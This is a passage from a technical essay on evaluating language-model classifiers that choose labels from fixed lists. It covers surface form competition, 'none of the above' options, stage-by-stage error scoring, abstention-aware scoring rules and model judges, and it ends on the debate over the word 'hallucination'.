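Here $\mathbf{L}$ is the set of labels and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the words of the review. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and the computation grows with the length of the list. It also puts long labels at a disadvantage, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Kasa and colleagues avoided this by renaming their labels so that each was a single token, which a shop with five-level category paths can't do.

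A less obvious problem is that the model assigns probability to wordings rather than meanings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving less for "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 also ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A."

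The same thing could happen with "brown coffee table" if a shop's list uses the trade name "Cocktail Tables". The numbers in this example are invented, and the model has not seen the list:

| Label | On the list? | Probability after the query | Probability without the query | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee Tables | no | 0.60 | | |
| Coffee Table | no | 0.22 | | |
| Cocktail Tables | yes | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 60 |
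| End Tables | yes | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8 |
| everything else | no | 0.07 | | |

The three names for a coffee table have a combined probability of 0.85, so the model has recognised the product. But comparing only the two listed labels gives "End Tables", by 0.08 to 0.03. Mapping by meaning would probably have got this right, because "Coffee Tables" and "Cocktail Tables" should have similar embeddings.

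To correct for how likely each label is regardless of the input, Holtzman and colleagues divide the label's probability by its probability after a short neutral text such as "The product category is:".

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \ \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(y_i \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the input with its prompt and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is the neutral text. "Cocktail Tables" is a rare phrase, but the query makes it 60 times more likely, so it scores higher than "End Tables". With the largest GPT-3 model, this method raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of school science questions and from 47.2% to 58.4% on sorting questions by type. It made almost no difference on sorting news by topic (75.4% and 74.7%).

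It is less certain how much of the gain comes from removing the competition between wordings. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing questions about cause and effect, so that the model scored the same text for every option and the wordings could not compete. If competition had been hurting plain probability's results, plain probability should have done better on the reversed questions. It did for four of the eight models they tried but did worse for three, including the largest.

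According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition can't change the answer if all unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the two best listed labels. In the example, the unlisted texts have 0.89 and the gap is 0.05, so competition could change the answer. If the prompt contained the list, the model might give 0.90 to "Cocktail Tables" and 0.04 to "End Tables", leaving 0.06 for everything else, which is less than the gap of 0.86. Showing the model the list is therefore a good idea even when the software enforces it, although putting more probability on the listed answers doesn't always improve accuracy.

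### Choosing from a shortlist

A model given a shortlist of entries found by a search can still choose a label outside it, but models rarely do. In Born and colleagues' study, providing a shortlist almost eliminated invented SNOMED CT codes.

A shortlist can also make the choice easier. In *From Haystack to Needle*, Vandemoortele, Steenwinckel and colleagues (2025) shorten the list over several rounds. They first have a language model label a batch of texts using the full list, then train a small conventional classifier on those labels. For each text, the next prompt includes only the model's previous answer and the labels whose probability, according to the classifier, is at least a set fraction of the top label's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top label has a probability of 0.6, every label with 0.06 or more stays. After the last round, they use the model's most frequent answer for each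 text. Compared with using the full list once, this improved the average F1 score across categories by 7.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assume, however, that every text belongs to exactly one listed category.

The test of 33 models on primary-care codes, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, did not assume this. Its inputs were 437 real search queries in Brazilian Portuguese, and each prompt contained 10 to 200 search results with their codes. Models were supposed to return an empty answer if no result was good enough. Invented codes almost disappeared. The best model reached an F1 of 0.87, but taking the first search result already scored 0.80, so accuracy improved less than the high scores suggest.

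The models had more trouble deciding when to leave the answer empty. The published precision and recall imply that roughly 30 to 35 queries had no relevant code among their ten search results. Llama 3 70B gave a code for 29 of them. GPT-4o did so for only 8, but it also left about 99 queries blank when the results did include a relevant code, compared with 8 for Llama 3 70B. A model that correctly leaves most unanswerable queries blank may therefore just be leaving too many queries blank overall.

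### What a restriction removes

*Hybrid-Code v2*, which describes a system for assigning ICD-10 diagnosis codes to hospital notes, gives the clearest statement of what a restriction can guarantee. A language model and a lookup table propose codes, and software rejects any code that isn't in the official codebook. The remaining codes must pass further checks, for instance that the note contains evidence of the condition and no denial of it.

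The codebook check by itself guarantees that the system never returns a non-existent code (Type I). There is no such guarantee against real codes that don't fit the patient (Type II). In the paper's example, a note reads "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan." I26.9 is a real code for pulmonary embolism, so it passes the codebook check, but it is wrong for this patient. The further checks catch some of these errors, but they rely on word patterns and embeddings, and 12% of the system's codes were still wrong.

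The comparison with other systems is hard to trust. The paper reports that 9% of GPT-4's codes did not exist when it ran at its least random setting, and 18% did not exist at a more random one. The paper also reports that 90% of the codes at the second setting were correct, but 90% and 18% add up to more than 100%. When the system ran without the check for denied conditions, 8% of its codes reportedly did not exist, although the codebook check should have removed them. The proof doesn't depend on any of these figures.

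A restriction can also turn an invented code into a real but wrong one. Suppose a model starts an invented Human Phenotype Ontology code with HP:000125. Constrained decoding might complete it as HP:0001250, seizure, or HP:0001251, ataxia, regardless of what the patient has. A lookup would catch the invented code but accept either of these. For arbitrary codes, rejecting an invented code is therefore safer than forcing the model to complete it as a real one.

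Restricting a model to its list may make little difference if the model has already learned the list well. Kasliwal and Singh's largest eBay model rarely produced topics outside its list but made many errors within it, so blocking off-list topics would leave nearly all of its errors uncorrected.

### Removing the right answer

Researchers can test whether a model detects that a list has no right entry by deleting the right entry and asking again. Xu and colleagues (2024) did this with three tasks in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*. In the first, models had to answer 1,000 questions about children's stories, each with four possible answers. In the second, they had to sort 1,000 messages to a bank into 77 categories. In the third, they had to pick which of four equations was missing from a research paper.

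After deleting the right answer, the researchers tried three prompts. One added "none-of-them" to the options, one instructed the model to return "none-of-them" if nothing was correct, and one gave no hint. With the first two, only "none-of-them" counted as correct. Without a hint, the researchers read the replies themselves and also accepted sensible new answers. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

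| Task and respondent | Right answer present | Deleted, "none" as an option | Deleted, "none" in the instructions | Deleted, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, people | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 98.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 41.3 |
| Stories, Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 49.8 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Stories, Llama 3 8B | 94.2 | 43.1 | 3.8 | 50.1 |
| Bank messages, GPT-4o | 69.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
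| Equations, GPT-4o | 44.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Four people answered a sample of the story questions and did almost as well when the right answer was missing as when it was included. GPT-4o nearly matched them when the right answer was included but fell well behind when it was missing. On the bank messages, GPT-4o almost always chose one of the 76 remaining categories.

Some of these failures are less serious because the off-list label is correct. For example, when the right answer to a story question was "Rick" and the options were Bob, James and Stephanie, some models replied "D. Rick", though there was no option D. Xu and colleagues accepted such replies when the prompt gave no hint, but marked them wrong in the other two versions, where the smaller open models often gave them anyway. That probably explains much of Llama 3's fall from 50.1% without a hint to 3.8%.

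The bank messages are also an unusually hard case. The categories overlap (both "card_payment_not_recognised" and "pending_card_payment" are on the list), so a label that nearly fits often remains after the right one is deleted. GPT-4o also chose a wrong category for about 31% of the messages when the right one was available, and deleting a category it would not have chosen should not change its answer. But it classified the other 69% correctly with the full list, and for nearly all of those it did not indicate that the right category was missing after the deletion.

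These models are from 2024, and newer ones probably do better, but *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) still found the weakness. When it replaced the correct answers in multiple-choice tests with "None of the Above", accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5%. Additional training on the problem raised accuracy to 57.7%.

A more recent paper, *Agentic Clustering* (2026), reports a far better result. Its system uses AI agents to draw up a list of categories for a collection of texts, and then sorts the texts into them. In a test with requests to a digital assistant, the list also had an "Out of scope" category, for a text that is "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". The classifier put 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests there, such as "can you group my photos by location", and only 96 of the 4,500 requests that did have a category. Better models may be one reason. The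 task was also different, because the out-of-scope requests did not come from a deleted category, although many were close to an existing one.

### The price of "none"

The value of a "none" option depends on how many inputs fit no category. In that test, almost a fifth of the requests were out of scope, and about 90% of the "Out of scope" labels were correct. Suppose a shop gets the same error rates, but only 100 of every 10,000 searches fit no category. The classifier catches 89 of these and wrongly rejects about 211 of the other 9,900. About 70% of its "Out of scope" labels are then wrong, though it is still right about almost all searches. If each of those 211 shoppers sees an empty page, the shop may prefer to leave out the "none" option and show irrelevant products to the few shoppers whose searches fit no category.

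Xu and colleagues propose a score, OmniAccuracy, that averages accuracy with the right label and accuracy without it:

$$\text{OmniAccuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{with}} + \overline{A}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $\overline{A}_{\text{without}}$ is the mean over the three prompts. For GPT-4o on the bank messages, this mean is about 3.2, so the score is 36.3. The score is a fair test of whether a model understands the task, but it treats inputs without a category as half of the total, a higher share than most real systems would see.

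They also tested how a "none" option affects accuracy when the right answer is present, by replacing one wrong answer with "none". On the story questions it made little difference. On the equations, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better with it, while Llama 3's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.3%. Llama 3 had looked unusually good at noticing deleted equations, with 38.9% correct when "none" was an option, but it seems to have chosen "none" often whether or not the right equation was there.

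Models can overuse catch-all categories in the same way. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested eight combinations of language model and prompt on requests to an IT help desk. For seven of them, the most frequent mistake was to file tickets from one particular category under "Miscellaneous". Llama filed 72 tickets about access there, including one that read "password hello please help passwords guest thank", even though the word "password" should have been enough to identify it.

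The wording of the option probably matters a lot. The description in *Agentic Clustering* expressly excludes poor fits, whereas "Miscellaneous" could easily be read as including them. Even so, the paper's classifier rejected "sorry i missed that" because it took the phrase for an apology rather than a request to repeat something. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a model may abstain because of the prompt rather than because it is unsure. So it makes sense to test the option on inputs that have a category as well as on those that don't.

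If software shows the model only the five most likely categories, a "none" option may not be among them, so *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) suggests always including a "refuse classification" option in the five.

A label for inputs that fit no category is best used only for those inputs. *Nemotron-CC-Math* also put every off-list answer under "other", so a document that the model labelled "geometry" would have gone there even though "mathematics" was on the list. Anyone who counts the documents under "other" can't tell how many fit none of the subjects. A separate marker for answers that the software could not match would have avoided this.

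### Who is responsible for a forced choice

Sometimes a list lacks an option it obviously needs. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 election-related texts into six kinds of manipulation, such as "Conspiracy" and "Trolling". The list had no category for texts that weren't manipulative, though some of the 900 plainly weren't. For one that began "Tennessee is certainly leading the country in innovation", the model answered "None" and "Not Applicable". The researchers counted these replies as parsing errors because they were not among the six categories, but they look more like correct answers to a badly designed question.

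The missing category also distorts the study's main result. When the prompt contained examples, 476 texts got no valid label, compared with 13 without examples, and Madhavan and colleagues conclude that examples can make a model much less reliable. But they describe 69 of the 476 texts as neutral or legitimate. The prompt without examples produced a valid label for all 69, and since the only valid labels were kinds of manipulation, it scored better partly because the model labelled more harmless texts as manipulative.

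Calling those labels hallucinations by the model would be incomplete, because the prompt asked which kind of manipulation a text contains, which presupposes that it contains one. Similarly, if a shop asks which of its categories best fits "tomato soup", "Food Storage & Canisters" may be the right answer. That answer becomes false when the shop presents it as the category the soup belongs to.

However, a model can object to a question. The people in Xu and colleagues' experiment did so 93% of the time without any hint, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of a model, at least if it can reply freely. A model that answers "canisters" with complete confidence without mentioning the problem has arguably misled the user, even if the question was a bad one.

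Running the same inputs again with a "none" option can separate errors caused by the task from errors made by the model. If the model now chooses "none", the original task forced the error, but if it still chooses canisters, it has misclassified the query. GPT-4o's results on the story questions give a rough idea of the proportions. It objected to about 41% of the impossible questions without a hint and to about 80% when the instructions allowed it. So the task caused the error on roughly 39% of the questions, and the model failed on the remaining 20% even with permission to decline. On the bank messages, permission hardly helped, so most of those errors come from the model, or from a list whose categories are too similar.

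With constrained decoding, the model has even less to do with the result. If it gives "Canned Soup" a probability of 0.95 and "Food Storage & Canisters" 0.001, and the software blocks everything that is not on the list, the result may be "Food Storage & Canisters" because every other listed label had an even lower probability. It makes little sense to say that the model hallucinated a label to which it gave almost no probability. The software could record the listed labels' total probability before blocking the rest, and flag the query if that total was very low. But the total was also fairly low, at 0.11, in the "Cocktail Tables" example, where the list did have a right entry under another name. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to see what the model would have written without the restriction, so it is worth letting the model write a free-form label for the flagged queries and checking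 whether the list has a close match, as it does for "Coffee Tables" but not for "Canned Soup".

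## Scoring the stages separately

A labelling system can return a wrong category because the model misread the input, because the software mapped the model's label to the wrong entry on the list, or because the list had no right entry and the software chose one anyway. A single accuracy figure combines these errors, so an engineer can't tell from it which part to fix. Scoring the stages separately takes little extra work, provided the software stores the model's original labels.

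### The procedure

Someone first has to write down the right entry for each test input, or note that the list has none. The rest takes five steps:

1. Keep the raw label exactly as the model wrote it, before any software tidies or replaces it.
2. Judge whether the raw label names the right kind of thing, ignoring the list. For "brown coffee table", *Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee* passes and *Furniture / Office Furniture / Desks* fails.
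3. Look up the raw label and record whether it is on the list. Software can do this.
4. If the mapping replaced the label, judge whether the new entry means the same as the raw label.
5. Judge the final label against the input. For a no-category input, the right result is no label.

Whoever judges the meaning in step 2 should preferably not know the result of step 3, because it is easy to accept a label just because it looks official. Step 4 compares the entry with the raw label, not the input. So if a model invents "pneumonia" and the software attaches the right code for it, the error counts under step 2.

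Occasionally two errors cancel out. Suppose the model writes "low desk" for a coffee table, and the mapping assigns this to the category for coffee tables. The final label is right, although neither stage worked correctly. Storing the results for each input is therefore better than keeping only the totals.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop tests its system on 1,000 searches. The list has a right category for 900 of them and none for the other 100, which include "tomato soup".

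| Searches | Model's raw label | What the system returns |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | right, in the list's exact words | the right category |
| 216 | right, but off-list | the right category |
| 24 | right, but off-list | a wrong category (mapping error) |
| 60 | wrong, but on the list | the same wrong category |
| 70 | apt, but the list has no such entry | nothing |
| 30 | apt, but the list has no such entry | some category anyway |

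Each step of the procedure now has a rate of its own:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: raw labels that are identical to the right entry | 600 of 900 | 66.7% |
| Meaning: raw labels that name the right kind of thing | 840 of 900 | 93.3% |
| Off-list: raw labels that are not on the list | 340 of 1,000 | 34.0% |
| Mapping: right off-list labels that reach the right entry | 216 of 240 | 90.0% |
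| Final label: searches that get the right category | 816 of 900 | 90.7% |
| Rejection: no-category searches that get no label | 70 of 100 | 70.0% |

The final accuracy follows from the earlier rates. The system gets a search right if the model writes the right entry verbatim, or if it writes a sound off-list label and the mapping succeeds:

$$\frac{600}{900} + \frac{240}{900} \times \frac{216}{240} = 0.667 + 0.267 \times 0.90 = 0.907$$

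The model misunderstood just 60 of the 900 searches, although judging by the exact-match rate alone would make it seem to fail on a third of them. A perfect mapping would raise the final accuracy to 93.3%, while getting those 60 searches right could raise it to 97.3% with the current mapping. Neither change would help with the 30 searches that should have got no label, because the model already understood them and no label on the list fits them. Those searches need a better rule for rejecting matches.

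This kind of breakdown has been useful in practice. In *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset*, D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2026) traced most of one library system's errors to the step that maps a model's keywords to official subject terms. But they include among these errors suggestions that were merely irrelevant to the publication, where the software correctly mapped a keyword that the model need not have written. Under the procedure above, those are not mapping errors.

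The same 1,000 searches also support four different "hallucination rates":

| What counts as a hallucination | Searches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any off-list label from the model | 340 | 34% |
| Any label from the model that is off-list or wrong | 400 | 40% |
| Any wrong final label | 114 | 11.4% |
| Any label that is wrong about the input | 60 | 6% |

The 34% and the 6% have no searches in common, because every off-list label in the example was right about the search and every misclassification used a listed category. A team could therefore bring the off-list rate down to zero without correcting any misclassifications. Doing so might even add some, because an accurate label for a search that fits no listed category has to be off-list. The test has 100 such searches, so a model that always describes the input correctly has an off-list rate of at least 10%.

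Published figures can differ just as much. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* describes a language model that sorted research abstracts by whether they supported possible Alzheimer's drugs. Experts checked 50 of the classifications and agreed with 82%. In the other nine, the model had chosen "Neutral" where the experts chose "Positive". It never presented a negative or unrelated abstract as good evidence, so the paper reports an error rate of 18% but no hallucinations. With only 50 abstracts, a true hallucination rate of up to about 6% could have produced none.

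A rate is therefore hard to use without its numerator and denominator. Anyone reporting a rate of invented codes should also state whether it counts every use of a code or each distinct code once.

### What a rejection is worth

Final accuracy on the 900 searches doesn't count the other 100. If the shop switched off rejection, all 100 would get a wrong category, but accuracy would still be 90.7%. Counting all 1,000 searches and treating a missing label as an error wouldn't help, because a rejection would then score no better than a wrong category.

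Kalai and colleagues criticise accuracy scores for this reason. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model can only gain by guessing, however unsure it is. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in the first version of their paper, nine give no credit for abstaining. They propose a rule with a confidence threshold $t$:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer} \\ 0 & \text{for abstaining} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

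An answer that has a probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. So it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is higher than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. At $t = 0.75$ it costs 3, although the first version of the paper misprints this as 2.

In the example, the system returns 816 right labels and 114 wrong ones and rejects 70 searches. At $t = 0.75$ its score is 816 − 3 × 114 = 474, or 0.474 per search. Without rejection it would have 184 wrong labels and a score of 264. The 70 rejections therefore raise the score by 210, but they don't affect accuracy on the 900 searches.

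One could argue that these rejections deserve more than zero, because "no category" is the complete and correct answer when someone searches for soup in a furniture shop. By contrast, a model that says it doesn't know someone's birthday is honest, but the user still lacks an answer that exists. If each correct rejection earns 1 point, the score rises to 544, or 0.544 per search.

This choice can affect which version of a system looks better. Suppose the shop raises the minimum similarity for a match. The stricter setting rejects all 100 no-category searches and 14 of the 24 mapping errors, but it also rejects 60 correct labels. That leaves 756 correct labels and 70 wrong ones.

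| Cost of a wrong label | Value of a correct rejection | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 816 | 756 |
| 1 | 0 | 702 | 686 |
| 1 | 1 | 772 | 786 |
| 3 | 0 | 474 | 546 |
| 3 | 1 | 544 | 646 |

The stricter setting rejects 104 labels that the original one accepted, and 60 of these (57.7%) were right. It therefore scores higher when $t$ is above 0.577 if rejections earn nothing, and even at $t = 0.5$ if correct rejections earn a point. Awarding the point seems fairer for inputs that the list might not cover, but it makes the score depend more on the share of such inputs in the test, so that share should be realistic.

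Kalai and colleagues also want the scoring included in the prompt, since a model can't adjust to a penalty that the prompt leaves out. This makes sense when the model itself determines whether to answer, for instance when it picks from a list that includes "none of these". In a system like Turnbull's, the mapping software handles rejection, so the shop has to build the penalty into the similarity threshold.

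The effect on rankings can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the prompt stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model too, presumably because it now guessed when instructed to.

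Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have left it out. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the results at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. Newer models may be better at judging their chances of being right.

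### How scoring changes a ranking

The German National Library's system, which maps freely written keywords to official subject terms, came fourth in a competition when its suggestions were compared with the subject terms already in a library's catalogue, and first when librarians judged them. *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, which used catalogue records from TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. TIB's librarians examined each system's top 20 suggestions for 122 records and marked each suggestion as correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or incorrect.

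The table shows recall, averaged over suggestion lists of different lengths. In the last column, only suggestions that the librarians marked as correct count.

| System | Existing annotations | Librarians' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Annif | 0.630 (first) | 0.448 (fourth) |
| DUTIR831 | 0.605 (second) | 0.485 (second) |
| RUC Team | 0.586 (third) | 0.465 (third) |
| German National Library | 0.563 (fourth) | 0.509 (first) |

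Annif, from the National Library of Finland, and the German system swapped places. Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen (2025) offer a plausible explanation in *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5*. Annif had learned from tens of thousands of existing records, so its suggestions resembled what TIB's cataloguers had chosen before. Systems that relied more on language models followed those choices less closely, but the librarians often liked their suggestions. Kluge and Kähler, who built the German system, point out that a term can describe a text well and still break the formal rules for cataloguing.

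The existing annotations may not be fully consistent either. With five suggestions per record, no system scored above 0.35 F1 against them, and Suominen and colleagues see this as a possible sign of inconsistency. Even an excellent system can't match two cataloguers who would choose different terms for the same book.

Still, the judges explain only part of the change. The comparison with the catalogue averaged recall over lists of up to 50 suggestions, but the German system returned only about 18 per record. It already ranked third in that comparison when only the first five or ten suggestions were counted. The librarians' ranking stopped at 20 suggestions, which suited the German system better. Annif may also have been at a disadvantage with the librarians, because the organisers judged a version that chose from about 79,000 subject terms, while the German system used the full list of about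 200,000.

A later competition produced no such reversal. Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen (2025), in *Annif at the GermEval-2025 LLMs4Subjects Task*, report that Annif came first and the German National Library second, both when scored against the existing annotations and when judged by librarians. Only three teams took part, and the librarians judged 50 records. By then Annif had added a language model to rate how well each candidate term fitted the text, an idea from the German library's system. So exact scoring against existing annotations can rank systems in the same order as experts do.

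*Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (Kähler, Konermann and colleagues, July 2026) reports the German National Library's own, larger comparison. It tested the library's ensemble of language models against conventional classifiers on German scientific books. XR-Transformer, the strongest conventional classifier when scored on exact label matches, learned from about 951,000 catalogued titles for one task and 167,000 longer texts for the other. The ensemble needed only a few examples in its prompts.

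For exact scoring, a suggestion had to match a term that the library's cataloguers had assigned. For graded scoring, subject experts rated each system's top five suggestions as false, slightly useful, useful or very useful. They judged how well each term would work as a search query for finding the book, even if the cataloguing rules would not allow that term. All scores in the table are F1 scores.

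| Task and scoring | XR-Transformer | Language model ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Titles, exact labels | 0.467 | 0.382 |
| Titles, exact labels, rare terms count more | 0.421 | 0.379 |
| Titles, expert ratings | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Longer texts, exact labels | 0.398 | 0.364 |
| Longer texts, exact labels, rare terms count more | 0.339 | 0.362 |
| Longer texts, expert ratings | 0.512 | 0.601 |

On the longer texts, giving rare terms more weight reversed the ranking without the need for experts. A conventional classifier learns each term from examples, so it has few examples to learn from when cataloguers seldom use a term. These specialised terms are often the ones readers need most, so it makes sense to report a weighted score as well.

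The graded version of precision adds the experts' ratings to the exact matches. If $\text{tp}$ is the number of suggestions that match the catalogue, $\text{fp}$ the number that don't, and $r_i$ the rating of each non-matching suggestion on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{graded precision} = \frac{\text{tp} + \sum_i r_i}{\text{tp} + \text{fp}}.$$

Suppose two of five suggestions match the catalogue, and the experts rate the other three very useful (1), slightly useful (1/3) and false (0). Exact precision is 2/5, or 0.40, but graded precision is (2 + 1 + 1/3)/5, or 0.67.

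Much of the ensemble's lead comes from suggestions in the middle of the scale. Its share of "very useful" terms was only a little larger than the other systems', but it had many more "useful" and "slightly useful" terms and fewer that were plainly wrong. A library that wanted only very useful terms would see less difference between the systems.

The two kinds of scores also differ in other ways. Exact scoring used the best cut-off for each system, while graded scoring always used the top five. The experts rated each system on different books, 586 for XR-Transformer and 555 for the ensemble, so that nobody saw the same book twice. The 95% confidence intervals on titles don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the library's own experts supplied the ratings for a system that the library had developed. Even so, the result supports the reversal at SemEval, and I would not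 dismiss either ranking. The exact scores measure how closely a system follows the cataloguing rules, while the ratings measure how useful its search terms are to readers.

### Partial credit for near misses

Experts are expensive, so evaluators often look for a cheaper way to separate near misses from serious errors. Kluge and Kähler separated them by hand for 50 records with 140 correct terms in total. Their system found 86 of the terms (61.4%). For another 20 (14.3%) it suggested a close term, such as "agriculture" instead of "agricultural policy", and for 34 (24.3%) it suggested nothing similar. If a close suggestion earns half a point, the system's score rises from 61.4% to 68.6%. But the half point is arbitrary, and the three separate figures are more informative than the combined score.

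If the list is a hierarchy, software can calculate the credit. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses hierarchical precision and recall, which compare the path to the predicted category with the path to the right one. With $A(\hat{y})$ for the set of levels on the predicted path and $A(y)$ for those on the right path,

$$hP = \frac{|A(\hat{y}) \cap A(y)|}{|A(\hat{y})|}, \qquad hR = \frac{|A(\hat{y}) \cap A(y)|}{|A(y)|}.$$

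Hierarchical precision falls when the prediction includes wrong levels, and hierarchical recall falls when the prediction omits correct ones. The hierarchical F1 score is their harmonic mean.

The right path for "brown coffee table" has four levels: *Furniture / Living Room Furniture / Coffee Tables & End Tables / Coffee Tables*. If a system stops after the third level, everything it returned is correct, so $hP$ is 1, but $hR$ is 3/4, and the F1 score is 0.86. If it instead returns the three-level path for desks, only *Furniture* is correct, so $hP$ is 1/3, $hR$ is 1/4 and the F1 score is 0.29.

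That score is still generous for showing desks to someone who wants a coffee table. In a furniture shop, nearly every wrong category earns some credit because it starts with *Furniture*. Leaving the top level out of the calculation would reduce the score for desks to zero. The value of a near miss also depends on which products the shopper sees. A shopper who lands on the page for coffee tables and end tables will probably find what she wants, but a page that shows only end tables is not much use to her, even though it is just one level away.

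These scores work only for final labels. If software compares the words, the invented path *Furniture / Living Room / Tables / Coffee* shares only one level with the real path, so its F1 score would be 0.25, lower than the score for the desks path. Scoring the meaning of a raw label requires a judge who can recognise that "Living Room" and "Living Room Furniture" are the same thing.

### When a model is the judge

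For thousands of raw labels, that judge is usually another language model. Kalai and colleagues warn that model graders in benchmarks may sometimes mark a wrong but convincing answer as correct. This is a particular concern for category labels, because a wrong label can look as plausible as a right one.

A judge can be unreliable even if its total looks right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model judge accepts 98% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones. In the shop's test, it would accept about 823 of the 840 right labels and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. The total of 841, or 93.5%, is very close to the true figure of 93.3%. Yet the judge would have missed 18 misclassifications and reported about 17 that don't exist. If an engineer read the rejected labels to see what went wrong, more than a quarter of them would be right.

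If people check a sample of the judgements, the evaluator can at least correct the total:

$$a = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Here $m$ is the share of all labels that the judge accepts, $s$ the share of right labels it accepts, $f$ the share of wrong labels it accepts, and $a$ the estimated true accuracy. With $m = 0.935$, $s = 0.98$ and $f = 0.30$, the formula gives 0.934, which differs from the true 0.933 only because $m$ is rounded. Estimating $f$ is difficult because a random sample of 100 of the shop's 900 labels would contain only about seven wrong ones. People therefore have to check several hundred labels or add known errors to the sample. Known errors are a good substitute only if they are as hard to spot as the model's own errors.

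The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every system. If the judge tends to accept labels in one model's style, it will favour that model, and the evaluator needs separate values of $s$ and $f$ for each system before comparing the systems.

People's standards vary as well. At SemEval, 53% of the German system's first five suggestions were right if only terms marked "correct" counted, and 74% if technically correct but irrelevant terms counted too. Anyone writing instructions for a judge, human or automated, has to specify which standard to use, because asking whether a label is "acceptable" leaves that open.

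### When only the exact code is usable

Strict scoring is better when a near miss has no value to whoever receives it. For example, a billing system that accepts only codes from the official list will reject a bill if the code is almost correct but has an ending that doesn't exist. If codes are arbitrary, partial credit for similar digits would only reward luck.

Names of people and places can also need strict scoring. Kähler and colleagues note that a subject such as "agriculture" can be more or less relevant to a book, while a named person or place usually either applies or doesn't. A record that names the wrong person is wrong even if the two people did similar work. Their benchmark treated both kinds of labels alike, which they list as a limitation.

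A model can identify a suitable subject but fail to return it in a usable form. The SemEval organisers built a comparison system with GPT-4o, which searched the subject list and had to return 50 valid terms in a fixed format. For some records, D'Souza and colleagues got malformed codes or output in the wrong structure and had to run the system again. A judge who looked only at the meaning of the suggestions might have accepted some of them, but the library's software could not have used them.

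Exact scoring is also cheap, it gives the same result every time, and a persuasive label can't influence it. Its main weakness is that it depends on a complete reference. Only 25% of the German system's first five suggestions matched the existing catalogue, less than half the share that the librarians accepted. The two figures come from different sets of records, and the catalogue usually lists only a few terms per record, which limits how high the first figure can go. But some of the difference must be due to good terms that no cataloguer had entered. If an input has more than one acceptable code, the reference should therefore list all of them before the test.

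An evaluator can score the final label strictly and the raw label more leniently. If the furniture shop's software accepted only listed paths and had no mapping, the system would deliver 600 usable labels for the 900 searches, and 66.7% would be a fair score. The raw labels would still have the right meaning for 93.3% of the searches, so the shop would know that it needs a mapping step more than a better model.

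## Naming the errors, and the dispute over the word

Most readers will expect the furniture shop's error report to use the word "hallucination". Philosophers and psychiatrists have proposed replacing the word, usually because it suggests something false about how language models work. For a labelling system, it matters more whether a term identifies what went wrong, and some of the proposed replacements do this no better than "hallucination" does.

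### Hallucinating without senses

*Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* defines a human hallucination as an experience that resembles perception but has no matching stimulus in the outside world, such as hearing a voice in a silent room. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that hallucination explains nothing as a metaphor for chatbot errors. Only conscious beings can hallucinate, they write, and there is no evidence that chatbots are conscious. They add that hallucinations belong to perception, while writing an answer is a kind of action. Researchers also disagree about what human hallucinations are, so the metaphor compares chatbots with something unclear.

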